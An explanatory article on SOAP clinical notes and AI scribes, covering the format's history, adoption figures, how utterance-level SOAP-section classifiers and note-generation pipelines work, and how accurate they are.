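# Automated clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations: SOAP-section classifiers and their safety

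## What is a SOAP note, and how is one made from a recorded visit?

A SOAP note is a clinician's written account of a visit in four parts. Subjective is what the patient reports, Objective is what the clinician observes or measures, Assessment is the clinician's judgement, and Plan is what happens next. Clinicians have written such notes for about half a century, and since about 2023 many have used AI scribes to draft them. An AI scribe records the conversation, turns it into text and drafts the note, usually with a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, which enables it to write and summarise. A SOAP-section classifier, an older kind of program, does one part of this job by assigning each utterance (a sentence or short turn of speech) in a transcript to one of the four sections or to "none".

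A short invented visit shows the sorting. A woman with high blood pressure has come in about a cough.

| No. | Utterance | Speaker | Section |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Come on in. Did you find parking all right? | Doctor | None |
| 2 | I've had this dry cough for three weeks, and it's worse at night. | Patient | Subjective |
| 3 | No fever, and nothing comes up. | Patient | Subjective |
| 4 | Your lungs are clear, and your blood pressure is 128 over 78. | Doctor | Objective |
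| 5 | I think it's the lisinopril, the blood pressure pill you started in the spring. | Doctor | Assessment |
| 6 | So it isn't an infection? | Patient | Assessment |
| 7 | I want you to stop the lisinopril today and start losartan, 50 milligrams once a day. | Doctor | Plan |
| 8 | I take ibuprofen most days for my knee, by the way. | Patient | Subjective |
| 9 | Switch to acetaminophen for the knee, and get a kidney blood test in two weeks. | Doctor | Plan |
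| 10 | Blood test in two weeks, okay. | Patient | Plan |

The finished note might read:

> Subjective: Dry cough for three weeks, worse at night. No fever or sputum. Takes ibuprofen most days for knee pain.
> Objective: Lungs clear. Blood pressure 128/78.
> Assessment: Cough probably due to lisinopril.
> Plan: Stop lisinopril, start losartan 50 mg daily. Acetaminophen in place of ibuprofen. Kidney blood test in two weeks.

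The ibuprofen came up after the doctor had begun on the plan, but it belongs at the top of the note with the rest of the patient's history. The speaker doesn't determine the section either. Schloss and Konam (2020), in *Towards an Automated SOAP Note*, an early study from the scribe company Abridge, give the example of a doctor remarking that the patient takes flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, twice a day. This goes under Subjective because it is medication history, whoever says it. A patient's question about her MRI results goes under Objective because results of earlier tests count as observations. Patients rarely make assessments or plans, but they ask about them and repeat them back, as in utterances 6 and 10. Utterance 5 contains both a judgement and a piece of drug history, so a classifier that gives one label per utterance has to drop one of them.

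### Where the format came from, and who reads it

The SOAP format goes back to Lawrence Weed, an American physician and biochemist. According to *For Whom the Note Scrolls* (Wise, 2024), he began to worry about his trainees' haphazard notes while teaching at Yale in the 1950s. He first published his complaints in *Medical Records, Patient Care, and Medical Education* (Weed, 1964). Four years later, *Medical Records that Guide and Teach (Part I)* (Weed, 1968) called for a more organized record, better use of non-physician staff and a more positive attitude to the computer, so automation was part of his plan from early on.

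Hospitals of the time filed paper by source, keeping X-rays, laboratory sheets and doctors' notes in separate groups. In a 1971 lecture, which the health-technology site HIStalk transcribed as *Larry Weed Internal Medicine Grand Rounds Transcript* (2022), Weed leafed through a chart from the host clinic and showed that he could not tell what the patient's problems were or which problem each order was for. An order for penicillin might be for the ear, the pneumonia or the urinary infection. He proposed organizing the record around a numbered list of problems, with a plan for each and progress notes that carried the same numbers. In each progress note, he told the audience, "Always give the patient's point of view first," then the objective data, the interpretation and the next step.

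Each SOAP note therefore originally covered one problem. A patient with heart failure, a broken hip and an ear infection would get three short SOAP notes on the same day. The invented note above follows a looser practice, using one set of headings for the whole visit.

Medicine adopted the system quickly and on little evidence. Froom (1977), in *An Integrated Medical Record and Data System for Primary Care*, found that 82% of medical schools taught it by 1972, and the Veterans Administration, which runs hospitals for former US soldiers, had made it compulsory. Yet he could find only two studies that compared it with the older kind of record. One looked at anemia care in a single hospital before and after the change, and the other tested how quickly and accurately readers could answer factual questions from a chart. Neither found an advantage, though critics replied that the hospital in the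 first study had barely put the system in place. Froom still considered it attractive and logical. Rector, Nolan and Kay (1991), in *Foundations for an Electronic Medical Record*, argued that a record must above all be faithful to what clinicians have heard, seen, thought and done, which matches the four sections fairly well.

Several people depend on the note for different reasons. The next clinician needs to know what the last one found and decided, such as why the woman with the cough no longer takes lisinopril. Writing the note is also meant to help the doctor. Weed wanted it to force students to organize their thoughts, and for that reason Wise would discourage letting AI take over the Assessment and Plan.

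Wise points out that Weed's writings never consider a patient reading the record, but since April 2021 a US federal rule has given patients quick access to their notes. KFF Health News described a Pennsylvania patient whose doctor showed her the AI-drafted summary, already divided into sections, at the end of the visit. She could reread it at home on the clinic's website.

Insurers use the note to check that a visit was worth what the clinic charged. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, used to look for set numbers of examination findings and symptom questions. *Problem-oriented documentation*, a paper on tools for writing notes by problem, reports that new rules in January 2021 shifted the emphasis to the medical complexity of the problems. This change probably makes the Assessment and Plan matter more for payment than before. Courts also use the note. Hirsh (1975), in *Medical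 Records*, told family doctors that both the law and good practice obliged them to keep a current and adequate record for every patient.

### From audio to record

Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, observed consultations in the English Midlands during a pilot of one such product. Clinicians typically greeted the patient, asked for explicit consent and started recording on a desktop computer or a phone placed near enough to pick up both voices. They mostly stopped typing, but they had to change how they talked because the software works from what people say aloud. If a doctor listens to a chest without describing the findings, the recording doesn't capture them, so utterance 4 can reach the note only because the doctor spoke it.

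Speech recognition then turns the audio into text. Engineers measure its quality by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in a careful human transcript. For example, the software might transcribe "I want you to stop the lisinopril today" as "I want you to stop the listen pro today". That is one wrong word and one extra word in an eight-word sentence, an error rate of 25%. The measure counts every error equally, whether the word is a drug name or "the".

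The software must also work out who spoke. A step called diarization separates the voices but does not identify which one is the doctor's. Schloss and Konam treated that as a separate labelling task, with the choices doctor, patient, caregiver and other. The speaker's role can change the meaning of a statement, since "no fever" is a report from the patient but a finding from a doctor holding a thermometer. Schloss and Konam also split the machine transcript at each change of speaker, then into sentences at the recognizer's punctuation, and all later steps used these units.

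The next step is to select what belongs in the medical record, which includes the cough but not the parking. A SOAP-section classifier selects and sorts in one step because it has a fifth label, "none", for whatever should be left out. Another program or a person must then write sentences from what it has kept. A large language model can take the whole transcript and select, sort and write together. Clinics guide it with templates that set the headings, and O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) note in *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, that some products may also draw on the patient's existing record. The same recording can also be used to produce a referral letter or a plain-language summary for the patient.

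*Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of the Cleveland Clinic's rollout, describes the output as a formatted draft for the clinician to review, edit and sign. Once signed, the draft becomes part of the medical record. Some scribes connect to the electronic record and insert the text directly, but when the scribe runs separately, as on the phones in the Midlands pilot, the clinician copies and pastes it. What happens to the audio depends on the product. O'Kane and colleagues prefer automatic deletion where appropriate, in which case the signed note may soon be the main surviving account of the conversation.

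### Why clinics want scribes, and how many use them

Automated notes are appealing because they could reduce paperwork. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), a study from Emory University, cites an estimate of nearly two hours of documentation for every hour of direct clinical time. Schloss and Konam take the same figure from the same 2016 research but call it administrative work, which is a wider category. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* gives a lower figure of at most a quarter of a shift, since clinicians spend up to half of a shift at a computer and up to half of that time documenting. Both loads are heavy, and researchers have repeatedly linked documentation to burnout. These figures don't show whether scribes lighten the load once a doctor has checked the draft.

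How common AI scribes are depends on what one counts. The Emory researchers looked at US hospitals that use Epic, the country's largest electronic record system. In June 2025, 1,744 of 2,784 such hospitals, or 62.6%, belonged to health systems that had installed an AI scribe or were installing one. This figure measures access, since a hospital counted even if only a few of its doctors had tried the tool. The study did not cover hospitals on other record systems. In 2026, a survey reported by the trade outlet Fierce Healthcare in *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* put AI note-taking at 68% of health systems.

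Fewer individual doctors use AI scribes. In the American Medical Association's (AMA) 2026 survey, 81% of US physicians used AI in practice, but that figure includes uses such as literature summaries and translation. Only 28% used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, according to the survey breakdown in Becker's *Physicians' AI use doubles in 3 years*. Doximity, a networking site for doctors, surveyed 3,151 US physicians and found that 29% used AI for voice-based documentation and scribing, according to HIT Consultant (2026). Neither category matches AI scribes exactly, but slightly under 30% is a fair estimate of how many US physicians used them in early 2026.

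British figures are less settled. Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI in primary care*, surveyed 1,003 general practitioners in August 2025 and found that 14% used scribes. Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, surveyed 598 a month later and found that 40% did, in an average of 60% of their consultations. Neither sample was random, so the difference doesn't show that use grew in that month. One team recruited through an online network for doctors, and the other through a market research company whose respondents were younger and more often male than the profession. The true figure for autumn 2025 could be anywhere between 14% and 40%.

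### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers score a classifier by comparing its labels with labels that people have assigned. Three numbers recur, and each belongs to one section at a time. Precision is the share of utterances given a label that deserved it. Recall is the share of utterances deserving the label that got it. F1 combines the two as a harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

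The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a classifier can't get a high F1 by doing well on only one of them. If it labeled all ten utterances of the invented visit Plan, its recall for Plan would be 1.00 and its precision 0.30. Their ordinary average would be 0.65, but F1 would be 0.46.

Now suppose a better classifier labels eight of the ten utterances correctly. It mislabels utterance 4, the examination findings, as Subjective and utterance 10, the patient's repetition of the plan, as none.

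| Section | Belong there | Given the label | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Objective | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Assessment | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Plan | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| None | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

(With no utterance labelled Objective, precision there is strictly undefined; the usual convention sets it to zero.)

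Macro F1 is the average of the last column, 0.66. It is well below the 80% of labels that were right because every section counts equally and the single Objective utterance was missed. Equal weighting matters more in real conversations. In Schloss and Konam's training transcripts, 63% of utterances belonged to no section, 4% to Plan and 2% to Objective. A program that always answered "none" would be right 63% of the time, but it would be useless, and its macro F1 would be about 0.15.

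None of these scores reflects how much an utterance matters to the note. The classifier above missed utterance 10, which only repeats part of utterance 9, so the note would lose nothing. If it had missed utterance 7 instead, every number in the table would be the same, but the Plan would omit the change of drug.

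## How does a classifier sort a conversation into SOAP sections, and how accurate is it?

The best-documented SOAP-section classifier dates from 2020, about three years before large language models took over much of the note writing. Schloss and Konam built it at Abridge from recordings of real visits and described its labels, network and errors in detail. The network design is now outdated, but newer models face the same main difficulties, which came from the conversations and the labels.

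### Where the labels came from

A classifier learns from examples that people have already labelled. Abridge's annotators wrote a SOAP note from the transcript of each visit instead of labelling utterances directly. They had jobs such as medical transcription and billing, and were trained for this task. Each note was a list of small observations. Each observation had a short summary, such as "Patient is currently on Plavix", a few tags, such as the drug's name, and pointers to the utterances that supported it.

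Schloss and Konam then used the pointers to label the utterances. If an annotator had cited an utterance for something in the Plan, they labeled it "Plan", and they did the same for the other sections. They labeled uncited utterances "none". They did this for 8,130 visits, about 1,300 hours of speech.

This method saves work because annotators produce the labels as they write the notes. But an utterance is labeled "plan" only if an annotator cited it while writing the plan, which is narrower than being about the plan. In the invented visit, the doctor orders a kidney blood test in utterance 9 and the patient repeats it in utterance 10. One annotator might cite only utterance 9, so that utterance 10 is labeled "none", while another might cite both. Their notes would be identical, but the classifier would be trained on conflicting labels for utterance 10.

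The test transcripts were as imbalanced as the training ones, with 64% of utterances labeled "none", 17% Subjective, 12% Assessment, 4% Plan and 2% Objective. This imbalance complicates both training and scoring. A network trained only to maximize accuracy soon learns to predict "none" and rarely predicts the rare labels. Schloss and Konam countered this by penalizing mistakes on rare sections more heavily.

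### The network, step by step

The network turns words into numbers, combines the words into utterances, places each utterance in its context and then chooses a label.

It begins with ELMo, a language model from 2018 that represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector. The vector depends on the rest of the sentence, so "cold" gets different numbers in "I've had a cold" and "my feet are cold". Abridge continued ELMo's training on its own archive of 10,000 hours of transcribed visits, so that the vectors would suit the way people talk in clinics. ELMo has three layers, each of which produces its own vector for every word, and the classifier blends them:

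$$\mathbf{l}_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{3} a_{ijk}\,\mathbf{e}_{ijk}$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_{ijk}$ is layer $k$'s vector for word $j$ of utterance $i$, and the weights $a_{ijk}$ add up to 1.

The next step merges the word vectors into a single vector for the utterance. A plain average would give "the" as much influence as "lisinopril", so the network uses word attention, a weighted average whose weights it learns:

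$$\mathbf{u}_i = \sum_{j} a_{ij}\,\mathbf{l}_{ij}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{l}_{ij})}{\sum_{m}\exp(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{l}_{im})}$$

The product $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{l}_{ij}$ scores how much the word matters, and the fraction, called a softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, if an utterance had only two words, with scores of 2 and 0, their weights would be 0.88 and 0.12. Each utterance was limited to 32 words. In longer ones, common words such as "the" were removed first, and then any words after the thirty-second.

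So far the network has treated each utterance in isolation, which is often not enough. "Fifty milligrams, twice a day" belongs under Subjective if the doctor has just asked what the patient takes, and under Plan if the doctor is starting a new drug. To supply the context, Schloss and Konam used a bidirectional LSTM. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a running summary of what came before. The bidirectional version runs once from the start of the visit and once from the end, then joins the two summaries:

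$$\mathbf{c}_i = \left[\overrightarrow{\text{LSTM}}(\mathbf{u}_1,\dots,\mathbf{u}_i)\,;\ \overleftarrow{\text{LSTM}}(\mathbf{u}_n,\dots,\mathbf{u}_i)\right]$$

The vector $\mathbf{c}_i$ therefore represents utterance $i$ together with what people said before and after it.

Finally, a decoder, which is another LSTM running forwards through the visit, converts these vectors into five probabilities, one for each section and one for "none":

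$$P(\text{section}_i) = \text{softmax}\big(\mathbf{W}\,\text{LSTM}(\mathbf{c}_1,\dots,\mathbf{c}_i) + \mathbf{b}\big)$$

The classifier chooses the SOAP section with the highest probability, and a second decoder chooses the speaker's role in the same way. Schloss and Konam trained the two decoders together because the speaker's role helps predict the section, though it doesn't determine it.

Training adjusts all the weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows when the network gives the right answer a low probability. For the sections it has the form

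$$L = -\sum_i \omega_{y_i} \log P(y_i)$$

where $y_i$ is the correct label and $\omega_{y_i}$ is larger for rarer labels. The weight is inversely proportional to the label's frequency in the current batch of four transcripts. With the shares in the test set, one Plan utterance would count as much as sixteen "none" utterances.

### The results

On human transcripts, the full network labelled 68% of utterances correctly, compared with 64% for always answering "none". That is about nine more correct labels in a visit of 225 utterances. The difference was larger in macro F1, where the best version scored 0.48 and always answering "none" scored 0.16. Simpler programs that counted the words in each utterance but ignored their order scored at most 0.36.

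Most of the improvement over the simpler networks came from context. The table shows each section's F1 with and without the bidirectional LSTM, then the same network's F1 on speech-recognition transcripts. The last column shows how well two human annotators agreed on a separate set of visits.

| Section | Share of test utterances | Without context | With context | With context, machine transcript | Two annotators |
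|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Subjective | 17% | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Objective | 2% | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Assessment | 12% | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Plan | 4% | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Macro F1 | | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

Context raised the scores for every clinical section by 5 to 10 points. The section decoder added almost nothing once the bidirectional LSTM was in place. Schloss and Konam took the gain from context as a warning about the many systems of the time that looked up medical terms in a dictionary, since a lookup can identify "flecainide" but not whether the doctor is asking about it or prescribing it.

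These figures come from the network's raw probabilities. Schloss and Konam also tested calibrated probabilities, adjusted on a separate set of visits so that a stated probability of 30% would be right about 30% of the time. Calibration raised the score for Objective from 0.38 to 0.49 and for "none" from 0.67 to 0.79, but cut Assessment from 0.37 to 0.24 and left Plan at 0.34. The weighted loss probably explains much of this, because it trains the network to guess rare labels freely, and calibration changes many of those guesses back to "none". The best macro F1, 0.48, came from a calibrated version, while the best score for finding the Plan came from a different setting, though Plan F1 was about 0.35 in both.

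Google's standard speech recognition software got around 40% of words wrong on related recordings, yet using automatic transcripts lowered the best macro F1 only from 0.48 to 0.45. The test may have been lenient, however. The human labels were made for the human transcripts, so Schloss and Konam transferred them by aligning the two versions character by character. In their example, an instruction to start baby aspirin comes out as "We're going to start you baby as per him". The alignment gives such an utterance less weight as Plan and more as "none", because the instruction is no longer legible. If the recognizer garbles an instruction badly enough, the "correct" answer becomes "none", and the classifier isn't penalized for missing it.

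Training the network on machine transcripts as well as human ones didn't consistently help it classify the sections. It did help the network identify the speaker's role, which the speech recognizer had made much harder. When doctor and patient exchanged short replies such as "Okay" and "Mhm", the recognizer often put the breaks between speakers in the wrong places.

### How well do people agree?

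An F1 of 0.36 for Plan is low, but human annotators scored only 0.38 when compared with each other. Schloss and Konam had two annotators independently write notes for each of 599 visits, then treated one annotator's labels as the truth and the other's as predictions. The macro F1 was 0.47, which is 0.01 below the best classifier's. Accuracy was 54%, the same as labeling every utterance "none" would have achieved, because 54% of the utterances in those visits were "none".

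Schloss and Konam argue that the two notes may still have matched, because the annotators could have cited different evidence for the same statement. For example, a patient with diabetes may mention it many times in a visit, and any of those utterances would support the line "has diabetes".

Their figures only partly support this. Where both annotators had recorded the same observation, their tags overlapped by 83% and their evidence by 69%, which fits the benign explanation. But about 30% of the observations in one note did not appear in the other. So some of the disagreement was about what belonged in the note at all, which is more serious for a patient. Agreement was lowest, at 0.30, in the Assessment section, where annotators had a lot of freedom in what to write.

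The comparison with the classifier is also loose. The 599 visits all lasted about five minutes, while the classifier's test visits were of every length. The classifier also has an advantage because it learned from many annotators and can predict their typical choice, while a single annotator has personal habits. By "near human performance", Schloss and Konam mean that the classifier picked the same sentences as a given annotator about as often as another annotator did, not that it understood the visit as well. They sensibly concluded that their way of posing the problem left little room for improvement. They wrote that the final test was whether the utterances a model found were enough to write an acceptable note, and their scores could not measure that.

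### What the scores mean for one visit

A typical visit has 200 to 250 utterances, according to *Extracting Structured Data from Physician-Patient Conversations By Predicting Noteworthy Utterances* (Krishna, Pavel and colleagues, 2020). If 4% of a 225-utterance visit belongs to the Plan, that is 9 utterances. With precision and recall both at 0.36, the classifier finds about 3 of them, misses 6, and wrongly marks about 6 others as Plan. If an app used these labels to highlight the Plan for the patient, about two thirds of the highlights would be wrong by this standard, and about two thirds of the real Plan would be missing.

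A version that Abridge put into use did worse. *Towards Fairness in Classifying Medical Conversations into SOAP Sections* (Ferracane and Konam, 2021) reports a Plan F1 of 0.245 on 5,000 visits averaging 230 utterances. At that rate, the classifier would find about 2 of the 9 Plan utterances in an average visit, though a fifth of the visits had none.

A missed utterance isn't always a missed instruction, however. Doctors repeat themselves, patients repeat what they have heard, and the end of a visit often goes over the plan again. Krishna and colleagues found that each entry in a note rested on 3.85 lines of transcript on average. Suppose a change of drug comes up in four utterances and the classifier has a 36% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The chance that it catches at least one is

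$$1 - (1 - 0.36)^4 \approx 0.83$$

For an instruction that the doctor gives only once, the chance stays at 36%.

The 83% estimate is optimistic because the four chances are not independent. If the classifier misses one mention of a drug because of how the doctor talks about it, it may well miss all four. Catching one utterance may not be enough either, if that utterance is the patient's "okay, the new one" and the classifier dropped the sentence with the name and dose. Repetition also protects some instructions less than others. The main treatment probably comes up several times, but "skip the blood thinner on the morning of the procedure" may be said only once.

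A filter that makes mistakes can still help a later program. Krishna, Schloss and colleagues wanted to predict which of 15 common diagnoses were relevant to a visit. Whole conversations were too long for the language model they used, so they first trained a filter to pick out utterances that bore on diagnoses. Filtering raised F1, pooled over all the diagnoses, from 0.60 to 0.70. With the utterances that human annotators had cited for those diagnoses, F1 reached 0.85, so the filter gave less than half the improvement that the human selections did.

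### Classifiers with less data

Most research groups have far fewer annotated visits than the thousands Abridge had. A team in Toronto started with 800 dialogues bought from a data vendor. In *AutoScribe*, Khattak, Jeblee and colleagues (2019) first sorted utterances by form rather than by section, using categories such as questions, statements, and positive and negative answers. They could train this classifier on public recordings of ordinary phone calls and meetings, because questions look much the same in a clinic as elsewhere. Its F1 was 0.71 on 20 medical conversations. *Extracting relevant information from physician-patient dialogues for automated clinical note taking* (Jeblee, Khattak and colleagues, 2019) describes their fuller system, which also identified topics and relevant utterances. Schloss and Konam compared their own F1 scores for SOAP sections with the Toronto group's. Their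 scores were 5 to 18 points higher for Objective, Assessment and Plan and 2 points lower for Subjective, but the two groups had used different data, and the Toronto set was small.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2023), at Amazon and the University of Southern California, studied classification with little labelled data in *Clinical note section classification on doctor-patient conversations in low-resourced settings*. They had 6,860 labelled utterances from remote consultations between real clinicians and mock patients. Four of their six labels divided the patient's history into reported symptoms, denied symptoms, social history, and a group for medication, allergies and family history. The other two were Plan and "none", so there was no category for Objective or Assessment. About 15% of utterances were Plan, several times the share in Abridge's visits.

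They trained BERT, a pretrained language model, further on their labels. Adding the neighbouring utterances made it worse at first, apparently because it couldn't tell which utterance to label. It improved once they also marked each utterance as the clinician's or the patient's. With both changes, its accuracy was 10.7 points above a word-counting baseline, compared with 5.1 points for BERT on single utterances. One utterance on either side worked better than two. Schloss and Konam had given their network the whole conversation, but they had far more examples to train it on.

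The Amazon team also had 300,000 utterances from simulated visits without section labels. They automatically grouped these into 50 clusters of similar meaning and used their first classifier to identify which clusters most resembled each section. They then repeatedly drew one cluster per section to create many practice tasks. The model trained on these tasks before returning to the real labels, a technique called meta-learning. This raised accuracy by 2.7 points on human transcripts. On machine transcripts, the model was still 1.6 points more accurate than the ordinary method had been on human transcripts. The team published only differences from a baseline, so readers can't tell whether the finished classifier was good.

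Their labellers agreed closely, with a reliability above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They followed written rules for what counted as each section, including a rule to label only the doctor's plan and not the reasons for it. The contrast with Abridge suggests that people can sort utterances consistently when asked to do specifically that, although mock visits are probably tidier than real ones.

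### Large language models

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have used a large language model to label every utterance of real visits by SOAP section and reported F1 for each section. Developers now have less reason to run that test, since a model can write the note without first producing such labels. Several studies run similar tests, and their results depend heavily on the size of the unit the model labels.

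Small prompted models have done badly at classifying single utterances. In *Where does it hurt?*, Röhr, Roy and colleagues (2025) divided the SOAP sections into finer categories of what a doctor is doing, such as asking about acute symptoms or making a referral. They used 20 categories, including chitchat, to label about 5,500 turns from role-played visits. Older-style models trained on these labels reached an average precision, which combines precision and recall across all thresholds, of 0.69. Three general models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, given instructions and at most three examples, reached between 0.07 and 0.33.

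Röhr and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison may be unfair to large language models, since they chose small ones and did not train them. Their test was easier than Abridge's in some ways, because it covered only the doctors' utterances, which were long and mostly relevant, and only about a tenth of the labels were chitchat. Even so, the best model scored 0.21 on laboratory results, which it often mistook for other kinds of examination, compared with 0.86 on physical examinations.

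Finer labels are harder for both models and people to apply. In *Understanding Clinical Cognitive Dialogues Using Large Language Models*, Arumugam, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) labelled 8,250 utterances from memory and reasoning assessments with 56 categories of conversational function, such as "understanding check". The best macro F1 was 0.207. Human annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.457, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The models were much better at recognizing broad groups such as questions and statements. Five SOAP classes should be easier, but the study shows that language models can still struggle to label short, ambiguous remarks.

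In *Conversation as Measurement in Clinical Encounters*, Chen, Mau and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to divide 439 real visits at Stanford into longer stretches, or phases, including history, physical examination, assessment and plan. One of the researchers checked 212 phases against the transcripts and judged both the label and the timing correct in 94.8% of them. That is far above any result in the utterance studies, but the researcher was checking the model's answers rather than labelling the visits independently, and a yes-or-no check on a whole phase can miss short errors inside it. Phases also differ from SOAP labels. When the patient in the invented visit mentions her ibuprofen in the middle of the plan, the remark belongs to the plan phase, but its correct SOAP label is Subjective.

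The closest test for the Plan section involves extracting the doctor's orders from a conversation rather than labeling its utterances. *Overview of the MEDIQA-OE 2025 Shared Task on Medical Order Extraction* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which six teams used language models to list every medication, laboratory test, scan and follow-up that the doctor ordered in 100 simulated visits. The teams also had to give the reason for each order and the turns in which it came up. The rules excluded drugs that the patient already took unless the doctor explicitly renewed them. A SOAP-section classifier has to make the same distinction to separate Subjective from Plan.

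The winning team, which gave GPT-4 long and detailed instructions, reached an F1 of 0.818 for finding the orders but only 0.630 for pointing to the right turns. Similarly, annotators at Abridge agreed better on what to record than on which utterances to cite. When the organizers tried a simple prompt with GPT-4o, a related model, it scored 0.636 for the orders and 0.010 for the turns, so much of the winners' success came from their prompt. Newer models might well do better on both tasks.

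The competition also gives reason to be careful about assuming that visits repeat everything. In the organizers' sample dialogue, two turns support an order for the diuretic Lasix, but only one supports an order for a diabetes blood test, so a model that overlooks that turn will miss the test. Even a model that finds the right turn can make mistakes. *Assessing Large Language Models for Structured Medical Order Extraction* (2025), which describes the fifth-placed entry, lists vague timing and numbers among its models' typical errors, along with occasional invented content. Vague timing could leave a patient knowing that they need the blood test but not when to have it.

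## How do section labels become a finished note?

Turning a labeled transcript into a note requires merging the remarks about a cough into one line, shortening "I want you to stop the lisinopril today" to "Stop lisinopril", and removing repetitions. In the oldest design, a classifier selects and sorts the utterances, and a second model writes the note from them. In many recent systems, a large language model writes the note directly from the transcript, often one section at a time. Some commercial products also supply the labels alongside the note.

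### Extract, then write

Krishna, Khosla and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built the first complete pipeline from conversation to SOAP note, described in *Generating SOAP Notes from Doctor-Patient Conversations Using Modular Summarization Techniques* (2020). They used 6,862 real visits from Abridge, whose annotators had linked their notes to the transcripts much as they did for Schloss and Konam. An utterance counted as "noteworthy" if it supported at least one sentence in a note. The notes had up to 15 subsections, such as chief complaint, medications, and "prescriptions and therapeutics".

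Their best system, Cluster2Sent, works in three steps. First, a network much like Schloss and Konam's estimates how likely each utterance is to be noteworthy for each subsection. An utterance can go to several subsections, so utterance 5 of the invented visit, which names both a suspected cause and a drug, can go under both assessment and medications.

The second step groups the utterances within each subsection. Two utterances belong to the same cluster if at most τ other utterances lie between them, where τ is a set number, and clusters that contain such a pair are merged. The rule is crude but works well. Of the annotators' groups with two or more utterances, 82% were unbroken runs in the transcript, and using the annotators' own groups instead of the rule improved the scores by less than a point.

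Finally, T5, a pretrained model that turns one text into another, writes one sentence for each cluster. Its input is the subsection's name followed by the cluster. The name affects what T5 writes. From the same remarks about a patient's blood pressure and lisinopril, it wrote "low blood pressure" under review of systems and "lisinopril" under medications.

With τ set to 1 and no mistakes along the way, the invented visit would come out roughly like this:

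| Subsection | Utterances | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Chief complaint | 2 | Dry cough for three weeks, worse at night. |
| Review of systems | 3 | Denies fever and sputum. |
| Medications | 5 | Lisinopril. |
| Medications | 8 | Ibuprofen most days. |
| Assessment | 5, 6 | Cough probably due to lisinopril. |
| Prescriptions and therapeutics | 7, 9 | Stop lisinopril, start losartan 50 mg daily; acetaminophen for the knee. |
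| Diagnostics and appointments | 9, 10 | Kidney blood test in two weeks. |

Utterance 4 is missing because the 15 subsections include one for laboratory and imaging results but none for a physical examination, so "Lungs clear" would have to go under "miscellaneous" or be left out.

Krishna and colleagues compared this system with three simpler ones that left more of the work to the writing model. They scored the notes with ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap in individual words between a generated note and the human-written one, on a scale of 0 to 100.

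| Pipeline | What the writing model receives | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-1 if people pick the utterances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2Note | The whole conversation | 49.6 | n/a |
| Ext2Note | All noteworthy utterances together | 50.5 | 53.0 |
| Ext2Sec | One subsection's utterances at a time | 56.0 | 62.4 |
| Cluster2Sent | One cluster at a time | 57.5 | 66.5 |

A note picked at random from another patient's visit scored 35 because all SOAP notes share a vocabulary, so scores on this scale overstate a note's quality. Extracting the noteworthy utterances as a single group barely raised the score, and most of the gain came from sorting them by subsection.

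Part of the eight-point gain also came from a better text-generation model. Cluster2Sent used T5, but Conv2Note and Ext2Note used an older model because a whole conversation did not fit in memory with T5. When every pipeline used the older model, Cluster2Sent scored 55.6, about six points above Conv2Note and level with Ext2Sec.

People then judged every sentence of the notes for 45 visits. With Cluster2Sent and T5, 74.7% of sentences were worth keeping, compared with 62.0% for Conv2Note. The improvement was mainly in readability. Incoherent sentences fell from 17% to under 5%, while false sentences only fell from 10.5% to 9.8%, which is still nearly three per note. Sentences in the wrong section fell from 5.9% to 3.1%. Some of the workers who had written the training notes also served as the judges, so they probably favored the style of those notes.

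Abridge has also compared this approach with a large language model. In *Generating more faithful and consistent SOAP notes using attribute-specific parameters*, Ramprasad, Ferracane and Selvaraj (2023) gave GPT-3.5 utterances that annotators had picked for a subsection and asked it to write the entry. GPT-3.5 tended to summarize all of them, including remarks that belonged elsewhere. It kept 86% of the details that annotators had marked as important, against 69% for BART, a smaller model trained on Abridge's notes, but its entries were much less like the human-written ones.

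It also did worse than BART on direction, such as whether a drug is starting or stopping, with an F1 of 0.16 against 0.30. Both figures are low partly because the check looked for particular words. Giving BART a separate set of attention weights for each section raised the share of details it kept to 74%.

### Labels as a product feature

AWS HealthScribe is an Amazon cloud service that software companies build into their own scribes. It gives each turn of the dialogue one of four tags: Subjective, Objective, Assessment and Plan, or Visit Flow Management, which covers small talk and transitions. The question about parking would be Visit Flow Management, the cough and the ibuprofen would be Subjective, and the change of drug would be Assessment and Plan.

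Tagging whole turns is coarser than tagging utterances. In the invented visit, the doctor reports the clear lungs and then blames the lisinopril before the patient speaks again. If a turn lasts until the speaker changes, one tag has to cover both an Objective finding and an Assessment. Merging Assessment with Plan avoids a hard distinction, but an application can't use the merged tag to show a patient only the plan.

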